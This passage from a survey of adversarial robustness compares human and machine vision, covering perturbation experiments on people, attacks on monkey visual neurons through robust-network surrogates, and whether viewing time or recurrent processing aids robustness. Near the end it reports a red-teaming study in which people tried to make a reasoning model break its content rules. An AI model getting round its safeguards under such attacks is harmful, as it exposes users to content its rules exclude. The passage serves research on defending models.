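Experiment 4 is the most convincing. Participants saw the same kind of pair in all trials, but the question alternated between blocks, for example between "more cat-like" and "more truck-like". Their answers changed with the question. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or the noisier picture would have chosen the same one both times, and the bias would have averaged out to zero.

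At the smallest budget in Experiment 4, 2/255, people made the choice that the perturbation favored 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Each person answered 96 real questions, or about 24 at each budget if they were evenly divided, so the perturbation changed about half an answer per person, and it took hundreds of people to detect the effect. Some participants probably paid little attention on some trials, which would pull the result toward 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

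This effect is a bias in choosing between two nearly identical pictures, and it doesn't change what people recognize. Both pictures in a pair show the same omelet, so the omelet gives people no reason to pick either one as more like a cat, and a very weak influence can affect their choice. When people had to label single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

A simple model from the study of perception shows how far apart the two things are. Suppose each picture gives an impression of "catness" that varies at random from one look to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the perturbations move the two averages apart by $d$. A person who picks the picture with the stronger impression makes the predicted choice with probability

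$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $P$ of 52% corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.07. The network's 85.3% corresponds to about 1.5, which is 21 times as large. If a shift of 0.07 were enough to turn an omelet into a cat, people would already take unaltered omelets for cats about 47% of the time.

People start to lose some accuracy when perturbations are larger. In a side experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues had 50 people label single pictures as cats or dogs, with no time limit and perturbations of size 32/255. They were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbations were added upside down. The experiment cannot show whether the perturbations steered people toward the wrong answer or covered up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

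The network used to compute the attack also matters. In Experiment 5, 396 people compared perturbations from two types of network at 16/255. One type was convolutional, which builds up its answer from small neighborhoods of the picture, and the other used self-attention, which lets distant parts of the picture interact from the start. People more often picked the self-attention version as closer to the target class. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer whichever version had stronger edges, which fits the view that people rely on shape. The 52% figure therefore applies to one set of surrogate models, and better surrogates might raise it.

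Property R concerns what people recognize, so these results don't contradict it at small perturbation budgets. They do refute the stronger, common belief that such perturbations are meaningless noise to people. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even a weak bias can be reliable across a large population, and that a program can produce such images automatically. They tested only everyday categories such as cats and bottles, so it is still an open question whether this method could make a politician's face look more trustworthy.

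### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Researchers also dispute whether people can tell how a machine labeled an image that fooled it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures that networks had misclassified and asked them to guess the machine's label. In five of the eight experiments, the pictures were fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as some object. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and machines respond to some of the same features.

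Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and objected to the counting method. A person guessing blindly with 48 pictures and 48 labels would match the machine once on average, so anyone with two matches counted as "above chance". By that method, even blindfolded participants would show about 45% agreement. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 people given 48 labels matched it on half the pictures.

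Dujmović and colleagues also tested how much people's agreement with the network depends on the answer options. One fooling image is an orange curve that the network labels a volcano. That label is easy to guess if the other options are random objects, but much harder if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also show a glowing orange shape. Over ten such images with four options each, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with plausible ones, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, was more than 99% confident in its answer. People did no better than chance on patterns resembling television static, which the researchers generated themselves.

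People can often rule out labels that make no sense, but they seldom work out the machine's label from the picture alone. Dujmović and colleagues make the stronger case about the size of the agreement, but neither side claims that the pictures fool people. Zhou and Firestone explain their result by the difference between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier cannot express that difference, because it must always choose a label. The same distinction fits the omelet that looks slightly more like a cat. Even if people could guess every machine label, that would not be evidence against the robustness of their vision.

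One part of the dispute matters for the existence argument, which is whether people resist small perturbations only because they can't see them. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda, and suggest that the limits of the eye may be the reason. If so, human vision is weaker evidence, because it would show that coarse input protects a classifier but little about better ways of recognizing objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on obvious changes, such as a different color or an unusual pose, which people notice and disregard. The results at 2/255 also support their reply. The eye registers some of the perturbation, since it affects people's choices, yet people still see the omelet.

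### Noise, blur and other ordinary distortions

When people call human vision robust, they often mean that it copes with plainly visible changes such as blur, fog, noise and odd angles. No attacker designs these changes, and a system can handle them well while remaining easy to attack. Networks have improved much faster at handling them than at resisting attackers.

Early networks were far worse than people at recognizing distorted pictures. Training on one distortion made them better than people at that distortion, but the skill hardly carried over to others. Training on six kinds of distortion along with clean pictures did not help with a seventh. A 2021 comparison of 52 networks and 90 people found near-human accuracy, but according to Wichmann and Geirhos the networks' mistakes were still unlike human ones. Even for the best networks, agreement with people about which pictures were difficult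 was only half as high as agreement among people.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, question what it means that networks have caught up with people on distorted pictures. Networks now train on huge collections of web pictures, which already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones, so good scores on those distortions may only show familiarity. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six distortions designed to be very rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen people labeled distorted pictures in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each and 16 categories to choose from. The best networks matched or beat the best of these people.

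This reverses the old result, at least for pictures chosen to be hard. Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions that challenge people, and at the highest intensity either people or a standard network did no better than chance. People still do better than networks on some other distortions. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labeled photographs covered by a geometric pattern that had proved especially effective against some networks. They chose the right label from ten categories more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

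*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, under 133 combinations of distortion and strength. The families were Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma. A mild blur resembling textured glass lowered their accuracy on a test of visual questions by about 8 percentage points on average. Enlarging or warping the picture lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. How bad a picture looked poorly predicted how much accuracy fell, and slight spatial changes often did more harm than drastic changes in color or brightness. Everyday experience suggests that people would hardly notice some of these distortions.

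People also used to be better than machines at recognizing objects from unusual viewpoints. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a study in which a program searched for the camera angles that caused networks the most errors. Accuracy fell from 70–80% on ordinary photographs to below 20% for most networks, and the best stayed below 50%. People seem to recognize the same objects at once, although that judgment is based on looking at the published examples, not on a controlled test.

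Resistance to noise and resistance to attack are separate properties, but they are mathematically connected. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, that makes mistakes on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. The reason is a known fact about normally distributed noise. Add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of a photograph, and suppose that the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions wrong. Then at least half of all the noisy versions lie within an L2 distance of

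$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

of one that it gets wrong. Noise with an L2 length of 30, roughly the most that people are thought to tolerate, has a $\sigma$ of about 0.077 on a 224 × 224 picture. If an observer misread just 1% of such pictures, half of them would be within 0.18 of a misread one. That is about a tenth of the change made by turning one pixel from black to white.

The bound applies only to noisy pictures, so it doesn't refute the first premise for clean photographs. It also assumes that an observer always gives the same answer to the same picture. If people misread any given grainy photograph only occasionally, because their responses vary, their usual answer to each one could still be right, and the bound would not limit their robustness.

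## Attacks aimed at primate vision itself

Most of the perturbations that people have withstood came from attacks on standard networks. An attack exploits the features its target relies on, so it may not fool an observer who relies on different ones. People might therefore resist these attacks but still be fooled by small changes designed against the human visual system itself. Nobody can compute derivatives through a brain, but researchers have come closer by fitting models to recordings from monkey neurons and by using robust networks as surrogates.

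### Attacking neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo and colleagues recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. They had 21 usable recording sites, each picking up the combined firing of neighboring neurons. IT corresponds loosely to the layer of a network just before the one that scores the labels, so they compared the sites with single units in that layer.

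Write $r_i(x)$ for the response of site $i$ to image $x$. The site's sensitivity at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where the average runs over photographs and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unaltered ones. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst perturbation moves the response about as much as a switch to another photograph typically does. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts spikes per second and the arbitrary units of a network on the same scale.

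Finding the worst perturbation for a site requires a model of that site. Guo and colleagues started from a robust network and gave it one output per site. Each day for six days, they computed the perturbations that the model predicted would affect each site most, showed the monkey the altered and unaltered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and refitted the model to the responses. Between the second day and the sixth, the measured effect of perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7.

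The researchers also tried not to overstate the effect. The monkey saw the two versions of a picture about 25 minutes apart on average, so the site was unlikely to be responding less because the monkey had just seen the same picture. They counted a change in response as negative when it went against the direction the previous day's model had predicted, so that random variation in firing would cancel out.

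In a standard ResNet-50, the worst perturbations moved units by more than ten times their normal spread. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive. Surprisingly, units in two networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The true gap between these networks and the monkey may be wider, because the figure for the monkey's sites is a lower bound on their sensitivity.

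IT sites respond more strongly to some categories than to others, but small perturbations could override these preferences. For 17 sites, a perturbation with an average length of about 4 raised the response to a picture from a non-preferred category to the level of a preferred one. At length 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures mostly didn't look like members of those categories.

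People could barely see the smallest of these changes. Fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. With a perturbation of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the pictures were entirely different photographs, so they were paying attention.

### How perception could stay stable

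Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how primate vision can seem so robust when small changes to an image so easily alter its neurons' responses. Recognition may be less robust than people assume, and nobody had yet attacked it well enough to find out. Alternatively, an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that reads out their activity.

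Even without a special mechanism, recognition could be robust although single sites are sensitive. Each of these attacks aimed at one site in IT, which contains roughly 10 million neurons. If the brain recognizes a dog by weighing the activity of very many neurons, changing the activity of a few hardly matters. An attacker would have to change the activity of a large number together, in a way that makes the brain recognize a cat instead.

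Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed how independently images can change the activity of a few neural sites. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, with about ten sites in each. They recorded responses to some 10,000 photographs on one day and fitted a robust network to those responses overnight. The next day they showed the monkey new photographs, altered to shift the sites' combined activity in a chosen direction and no other.

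In one experiment, researchers targeted three sites in a group of seven, one at a time. The targeted site's average response rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. A site's whole normal range spans about 4. The other sites mostly stayed close to their usual responses. When the target was a combination of sites, the intended shift was typically 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times as large as the unintended one. The researchers found the changes to the photographs nearly imperceptible.

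They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. This fits the error-correction explanation, since an attacker could then change the neurons' activity substantially without altering what the animal sees. But they judged the visibility of the changes by eye and didn't test what anyone perceived. Ten sites are also a tiny sample, and a perturbation that doesn't affect the recorded neighbors may still change the activity of thousands of unrecorded neurons.

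Their model also predicted that no single pattern could be added to any photograph to produce a given shift, so the perturbation has to be computed for each picture. An attacker who wanted to affect how a person sees their surroundings, and not just a prepared image, would need to know in advance what the eye would receive.

### Changing what people report

Two of Guo's co-authors had meanwhile tested the other explanation, that recognition itself is fragile. In their 2023 experiments, Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each. The participants then had unlimited time to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle to measure how often each person answered at random, and the researchers corrected the results for this.

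The perturbations came from four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The version trained at a budget of 3 was the most effective. At a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard model had almost no effect. The disruption was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

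The effect also appeared with other starting images. People chose the target 55% of the time when the pictures came from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the starting image was pure random noise. The method also worked, though less well on average, for nine new animal categories that the network had not been trained to label. When Gaziv and colleagues targeted two categories at once, people's answers often divided between the two.

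They call these nearby changes "wormholes" between percepts. They don't claim that every photograph has one leading to every category, and the 60% figure suggests that some targets can't be reached at this budget. It may also mean that the network missed changes that exist, because it is an imperfect model of the visual system.

### Why robust networks make better surrogates

Perturbations of equal length had opposite effects depending on which network produced them. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, found the same contrast in neurons. They fitted a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one to face-selective regions of IT in two macaques, using responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well.

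Prince and colleagues then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven graded steps, meant to move the firing of a given site from below its normal response to above it. The average correlation between the intended steps and the actual firing was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. They also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak firing, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. The robust network had mostly changed the outlines of faces, while the standard one had changed textures such as hair and fur.

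Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) describes an extension of this work to five macaques and ten networks. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones again controlled the neurons best. Prince and co-workers released the full study in 2026, and Reznik and colleagues cite it for the same conclusion.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Suppose that a neuron's response to image features $x$ is $w^{*\top}x$, and that the fitted model has slightly wrong weights, $w=w^*+e$. Testing prediction means comparing $w^\top x$ with the real response on natural photographs, while attempting control means moving the image along $w$. Photographs vary little in their finest detail, so errors in the weights for that detail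 hardly affect the predictions. But when the model is used for control, much of the change goes into fine detail that the neuron ignores.

A small example shows how much the two tests can differ. Let $w^*$ have length 1, in a direction along which photographs have variance 1. Let $e$ have length 3, in a perpendicular direction along which they have variance 0.001. The error then adds a variance of $3^2\times0.001=0.009$ to the predictions, less than 1% of the variance in the neuron's responses. The model predicts that a step of length 1 along $w$ will raise the response by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. The real response rises by $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, which is a tenth of the predicted increase.

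A network can therefore predict brain responses well and still be a poor surrogate for designing attacks on the brain. So people's resistance to perturbations from standard networks is weak evidence that they would resist ones better aimed at human vision.

Robust networks are imperfect surrogates too. When Reznik and colleagues tested four of them on the images designed to make each disagree with another, the networks predicted an individual's choice only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The kind of adversarial training also matters. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the type that leads the public rankings, steered people much less effectively than those trained against L2 attacks.

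### Nearly eight times the crocodile budget

Such large effects on people are compatible with the crocodile conjecture in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, because the conjecture concerns much smaller perturbations. Its limit of 0.01 per pixel value allows an L2 length of at most 3.9 on a 224 × 224 color image, and a budget of 30 is 7.7 times as long.

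The results give the conjecture some support. Gaziv and colleagues found that disrupting people typically took a perturbation about twice as large as the one needed to disrupt a robust network to the same degree. If that ratio holds for small perturbations, one of length 3.9 would disrupt people about as much as one of length 1.9 disrupts the network, which was trained on perturbations of length up to 3. At around length 4, the large effects that researchers have measured are in neurons, such as the reversed preferences that Guo and colleagues found.

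Wichmann and Geirhos list human adversarial vulnerability among the myths of their field, while Gaziv and colleagues call the disruptions "massive". They disagree over how small a change must be to count. Wichmann and Geirhos note that a large enough budget makes the task trivial, because the attacker can replace the bananas with a crocodile. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is far too small to swap one whole picture for another, but an attacker doesn't have to replace the whole picture.

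### Misled, or shown a different picture

Tramèr and colleagues turned an image of a goldfinch into a pineapple with an L2 change of 19. Citing that work, Guo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that fooling people with an L2 budget above 20 is trivial, because one can paste in the target object without any model of the brain. They set aside earlier attacks on human vision for this reason. A year later, two of them worked with Gaziv on attacks with a budget of 30, which is above that threshold.

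If two photographs are 130 apart and the difference is spread evenly, copying a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels from one to the other makes a change of length $130\times s/224$, so a budget of $\epsilon$ allows a square about $1.7\epsilon$ pixels wide. At 3.9 the square is 7 pixels wide, too small to show a crocodile. At 30 it is 52 pixels wide and covers about 5% of the picture, which is more pixels than a whole CIFAR-10 image has.

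The attacks that Guo and colleagues set aside include one by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020). In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces like human faces, and noise patterns like faces. Their methods included simply blending the image with a picture of the target category, attacking 14 networks at once, and attacking a standard network fitted to 22 face-selective neurons in a monkey. People looked at each picture for at least a second and chose between two categories.

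The attack on 14 networks had essentially no effect on people or on monkey neurons, even at the largest budget. The attack through the neuron model was the most effective way to turn human faces into monkey faces. Its best version succeeded 64% of the time at the largest budget, while ordinary damage to the picture, such as blur or scrambling, made people give the wrong answer at most 14% of the time. Blending worked best in the other two directions, with success rates of 77% for monkey faces and 94% for noise. But a face laid over noise can still look like a face, as Yuan and colleagues remark, so a person who reports a face there is right.

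| Change to a 224 × 224 color image | L2 length | Multiple of the crocodile limit | Width of a pasted square of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that people could not detect (Guo and colleagues) | 1 | 0.3 | 2 pixels |
| Largest change under the crocodile conjecture | 3.9 | 1 | 7 pixels |
| Largest change in the usual ImageNet benchmark, 4/255 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 10 pixels |
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple (Tramèr and colleagues) | 19 | 4.9 | 33 pixels |
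| Main result on people (Gaziv and colleagues, 2023) | 30 | 7.7 | 52 pixels |
| Half of monkey faces taken for human (Yuan and colleagues) | 36 | 9.2 | 61 pixels |
| Half of human faces taken for monkey (Yuan and colleagues) | 42 | 10.7 | 72 pixels |

The lengths for Yuan and colleagues are converted from mean squared error, the measure they used. By that measure, the networks in their study needed less than a hundredth of the change that primates needed for these two reversals. Because mean squared error squares every difference, the gap is smaller in L2 length, where primates needed roughly 11 times as much change as the networks for one direction and 19 times as much for the other. Yuan and colleagues add that even this probably exaggerates the difference, since a picture is much easier to optimize against a network than against a primate.

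Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a random one from the target category, up to the same budget of 30, and people chose the target no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. The robust network's changes therefore used the budget much more efficiently than a faint overlay of a second image. But blending is a weak comparison because it spreads the budget thinly over the whole picture. A better control would be to paste in a small, sharp picture of the target animal, which would concentrate the budget in one place.

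Pasting a thumbnail of a cat into the corner of a dog picture would probably not reproduce the full result. The dog would still fill most of the frame, and people who have to choose the best description would often still say "dog". In the experiment, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time, so the perturbation must have removed or disguised the original animal as well as adding signs of another.

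Whether these people were mistaken again depends on whether we take the true class from the original photograph's label or from the judgment of viewers who aren't rushed. Dai and Gifford describe a simpler case, in which a faint overlay adds a recognizable parachute to a photograph or to random noise. They count this as evidence that human vision isn't robust, and conclude that a machine aligned with human vision shouldn't be robust to such changes either. But if the overlay does depict a parachute, a system that reports one isn't mistaken.

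People and the robust network both name the new category, though the network does so after a smaller change. The same standard has to apply to both, so if the network's answer was wrong, people's answers were wrong too.

### How far people are ahead of robust networks

The factor of two between people and the robust network is the most direct measurement of the human lead. The robust network here is the second one, which was trained separately from the network that produced the perturbations.

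The comparison is still tilted in people's favor. The second network shares its architecture, training photographs and training method with the one under attack, so it probably has many of the same weaknesses, while people share none of these things. An attack computed on a closer model of human vision would disrupt people with a smaller change, which would shrink or reverse their lead. Both networks were also ResNet-50s, a modest design by current standards, and Gaziv and colleagues tested no larger robust models.

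A simulation in the 2025 monkey study suggests how much an imperfect surrogate can weaken an attack. Gaziv and colleagues built a "digital monkey" out of units from their own network, fitted a model to it as they had to the real animals, and attacked it through that model. Even with as much fitting data as all of ImageNet, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was five times lower than the model predicted. The surrogate had exactly the right underlying network, and only the fitted connections to the sites were imperfect. The fivefold loss doesn't convert directly into a correction for the human figure, because the ratio doesn't measure perturbation size. But a real brain differs from its surrogate in far more ways, and those differences alone could easily produce a measured twofold lead.

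## Whether human robustness depends on time

The people in the wormhole experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second, but in daily life they can usually look for longer. Perhaps people are robust only when they can take their time, in which case human vision would be poor evidence about a classifier that has to answer in a few milliseconds. This objection depends on whether people are easier to fool when hurried, and the main evidence that they are is the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues.

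### What a mask is meant to cut off

Signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas, and later areas respond to more complex features than earlier ones. This first sweep is called feedforward processing, and it is the only kind most image classifiers use. The brain also has lateral connections between neurons in the same area and top-down connections from later areas back to earlier ones. Recurrent processing uses these connections, so the same neurons take part more than once.

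*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) proposes that top-down signals help the brain choose between competing guesses about a scene. The first sweep carries only a small part of the scene's information, so it often leaves more than one guess, such as 70% for a shape tilted clockwise and 30% for one tilted the other way. Later areas then send signals back to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, to check for details that would distinguish the guesses. Each guess gains or loses weight depending on whether neurons there respond as it predicts. The cycle can repeat until one guess is clearly favored or the image disappears.

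Experimenters can interfere with this by showing a picture briefly and immediately replacing it with an unrelated pattern, called a mask. By the time the query arrives, the early neurons are responding to the mask. *Vision* (2025), a paper on the same theory, puts the delay before the query arrives at about 30 to 40 milliseconds.

### Spider or snake in 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people in a dimmed room. In each trial, a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten masks of random black and white, each lasting 20 milliseconds. People then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of answers: dog or cat, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The researchers kept the exposure short partly so that people would make some mistakes on clean pictures, because a small effect is hard to detect when everyone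 is always right.

The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 steps and pushed each picture toward the other answer in its pair. The researchers computed them on ten networks and kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. The attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time on two other networks.

A perturbation might cause mistakes simply by making a picture harder to see, so as a control the researchers also added each perturbation upside down. A flipped perturbation is just as large and has the same texture, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the picture they were computed for. The flipped perturbations almost never fooled the two further networks.

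A second control tested whether the perturbations steer people toward a particular answer. In these trials both answers were wrong. For example, people might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". The perturbations were slightly larger, at 40/255. If the perturbations only degraded the image, people would choose the targeted answer half the time. They chose it more often than that in all three image groups, and the effect was largest for spiders and snakes and smallest for vegetables.

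When the right answer was available, most people did worse on the perturbed pictures than on either comparison.

| Group | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped version was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

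Veerabadran and colleagues published these data again in 2023 as their Experiment 1, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The later paper adds that the real perturbations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with flipped ones. The same attacks fooled the two additional networks on most pictures.

There is much less evidence that unhurried people resist these attacks. Elsayed and colleagues show one spider picture that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Thirteen participants later labeled it more accurately in an email survey with no time limit. Otherwise, the researchers ask readers to look at the printed examples and judge for themselves. The paper also includes a cat picture that looks more like a dog after an attack, even when viewed for a long time. The researchers chose that picture because the cat already resembled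 a dog, and they did not use it in the experiment.

### Two explanations and a missing comparison

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast. Unhurried people may be fundamentally more robust because of their lateral and top-down connections, in which case engineers should study those connections. Or they may still be highly vulnerable, but attacks computed on feedforward networks may not transfer to them because the architectures differ.

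Both explanations assume that extra time protects people from these attacks, but the best available comparison hardly supports that. In the untimed cat-and-dog experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, the real perturbations raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points compared with flipped ones, within the range of 4 to 9 points found for hurried viewers. The comparison is loose because the untimed participants were different people, recruited online, and the timed figure averages all three groups. Extra time also can't restore any parts of the animals that the perturbations covered up. Apart from the one spider picture, nobody has shown the same pictures to the same people with and without a time limit.

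It is also doubtful that the masks removed top-down processing. Zhaoping used an illusion to measure how quickly such processing takes effect. When a black dot and a white dot form a tilted pair on a gray background, people who see the pair out of the corner of the eye tend to see it tilted the other way. Looking straight at the pair removes the illusion, which Zhaoping attributes to top-down queries. If so, a mask that blocks the queries should bring the illusion back.

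Fifteen people looked at fields of such pairs for 10 to 100 milliseconds before a mask appeared, and reported the direction of tilt. At 10 milliseconds they were wrong more often than right, as expected from the illusion. At 20 milliseconds they were close to chance, and at 100 they were nearly perfect. In a model fitted to the results, perception depends mainly on the first sweep up to about 20 milliseconds and mainly on feedback beyond about 30.

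The pictures of spiders and snakes were visible for at least twice that long. Recognizing an animal is harder than judging the tilt of two dots and may need feedback from more distant brain areas, so the timing could differ. But the 2018 experiment probably compared people who had some feedback with people who had more, and can't show how well people would do without any feedback.

The results of Gaziv and colleagues count against the first explanation more directly, since their attacks disrupted people about equally at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Gaziv and colleagues showed a blank gray screen after each picture instead of a mask, so people's brains could keep processing the picture after it disappeared. Recurrent processing was therefore available at every viewing time, but it didn't protect people from the attacks.

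Those results also rule out the second explanation as Elsayed and colleagues worded it. The robust networks were also feedforward and differed from the standard one only in training, so a feedforward architecture doesn't prevent attacks from transferring to people who have time. The 2018 attack had a far smaller effect although it was allowed a larger change.

Looking for longer than 800 milliseconds might still help, since people keep improving for much longer at some visual judgments. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs. They correctly identified 72% of the generated ones after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. But that task involves searching for flaws, such as an object that couldn't work, while people can usually name an animal at a glance. If a perturbation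 has really turned the picture into one of a different animal, people who look longer will only become surer that they see the new animal.

### What a slow witness would prove

If people do turn out to need time, their vision would still show that robust perception is possible, because the existence proof does not depend on speed. But it would show only that a system can be robust if it has as long as a person needs. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 24 meters in 800 milliseconds. Evidence that people are robust when given time would not assure us that a driver, human or machine, can be robust within that distance.

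A content filter, which checks pictures before a website shows them, can often hold a picture back for a second, but it has to check a great many of them. At 1,000 pictures a second, a filter that takes 5 milliseconds of computation per picture needs 5 processors, and one that takes half a second needs 500. For live video, the delay matters as well as the amount of computation.

Human reaction times don't carry over directly to machines. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, while a computer chip performs billions of operations a second, so a loop that takes the brain 40 milliseconds might take a machine much less. If human robustness depends on time, the lesson for engineers would be that robust perception needs several rounds of processing, which they can test on artificial networks.

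### Extra rounds in artificial networks

Recurrent networks are more robust than feedforward networks to ordinary image corruption. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes recurrent classifiers trained on clean CIFAR images and tested on 15 kinds of corruption. These classifiers ran for more iterations on badly corrupted images and generally beat feedforward networks, with about a sixth as many parameters. The tests included no adversarial attacks.

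In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) did test attacks. One of their networks, RAFT, estimates motion in video and refines its estimate over repeated rounds. A small added network used RAFT's output to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer, while an attacker altered the object's surface texture.

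| Type of disturbance | Effect of more rounds (1, 6 or 12) |
|---|---|
| White-box attacks | More robust, with most of the gain in the main test between 6 and 12 |
| Transfer attacks, and attacks that only query the network | No change |
| Noise and flicker in the video | Most robust at 12 |
| Fog and jerky motion | Less robust, worst at 12 |

The extra rounds less than quadrupled the computation. But they had little or no consistent effect in a version of RAFT trained on coarser input, and each design was tested with only one trained network. The first two rows of the table also suggest that extra rounds may only make the gradient harder to follow, so that a white-box attacker misses textures that still work. If the rounds removed the harmful textures, they should protect against transfer attacks too.

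Memory also gives an attacker something to corrupt, and a second look is much less useful if the first has distorted the memory used to interpret it. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents that update an internal estimate of their surroundings with each video frame. Attacking the first half of an episode generally did more harm than attacking the same number of frames in the second half, because early errors stayed in the estimate after the attack stopped. Attacking only every other frame still did substantial damage.

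A system can also use extra computation to adjust itself to each picture. *TAME* (2026) does this for models that match pictures with written labels, by updating a small set of learned inputs, called prompts, before the model picks a label. A single update raised average accuracy under attack by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of prompt, and took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds per picture. In that time, the car at 30 meters per second travels 3 to 5 meters. An attacker who accounts for the update when designing the perturbation might remove part of the gain.

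### Models that reason before answering

Language models can use extra time differently, by writing out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could reason under attack. On text tasks with unambiguous rules, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as reasoning grew longer, without adversarial training. Forty people who tried to make o1-preview break its content rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest.

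Longer reasoning helped less with images. A version of o1 that accepts images had to label photographs from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures changed by up to 16/255 to fool chatbots. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the longest reasoning. They suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked picture, and tested this on three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model chose among 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the picture in writing.

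| Model | Adversarial training | Clean: at once → after reasoning | Attacked: at once → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
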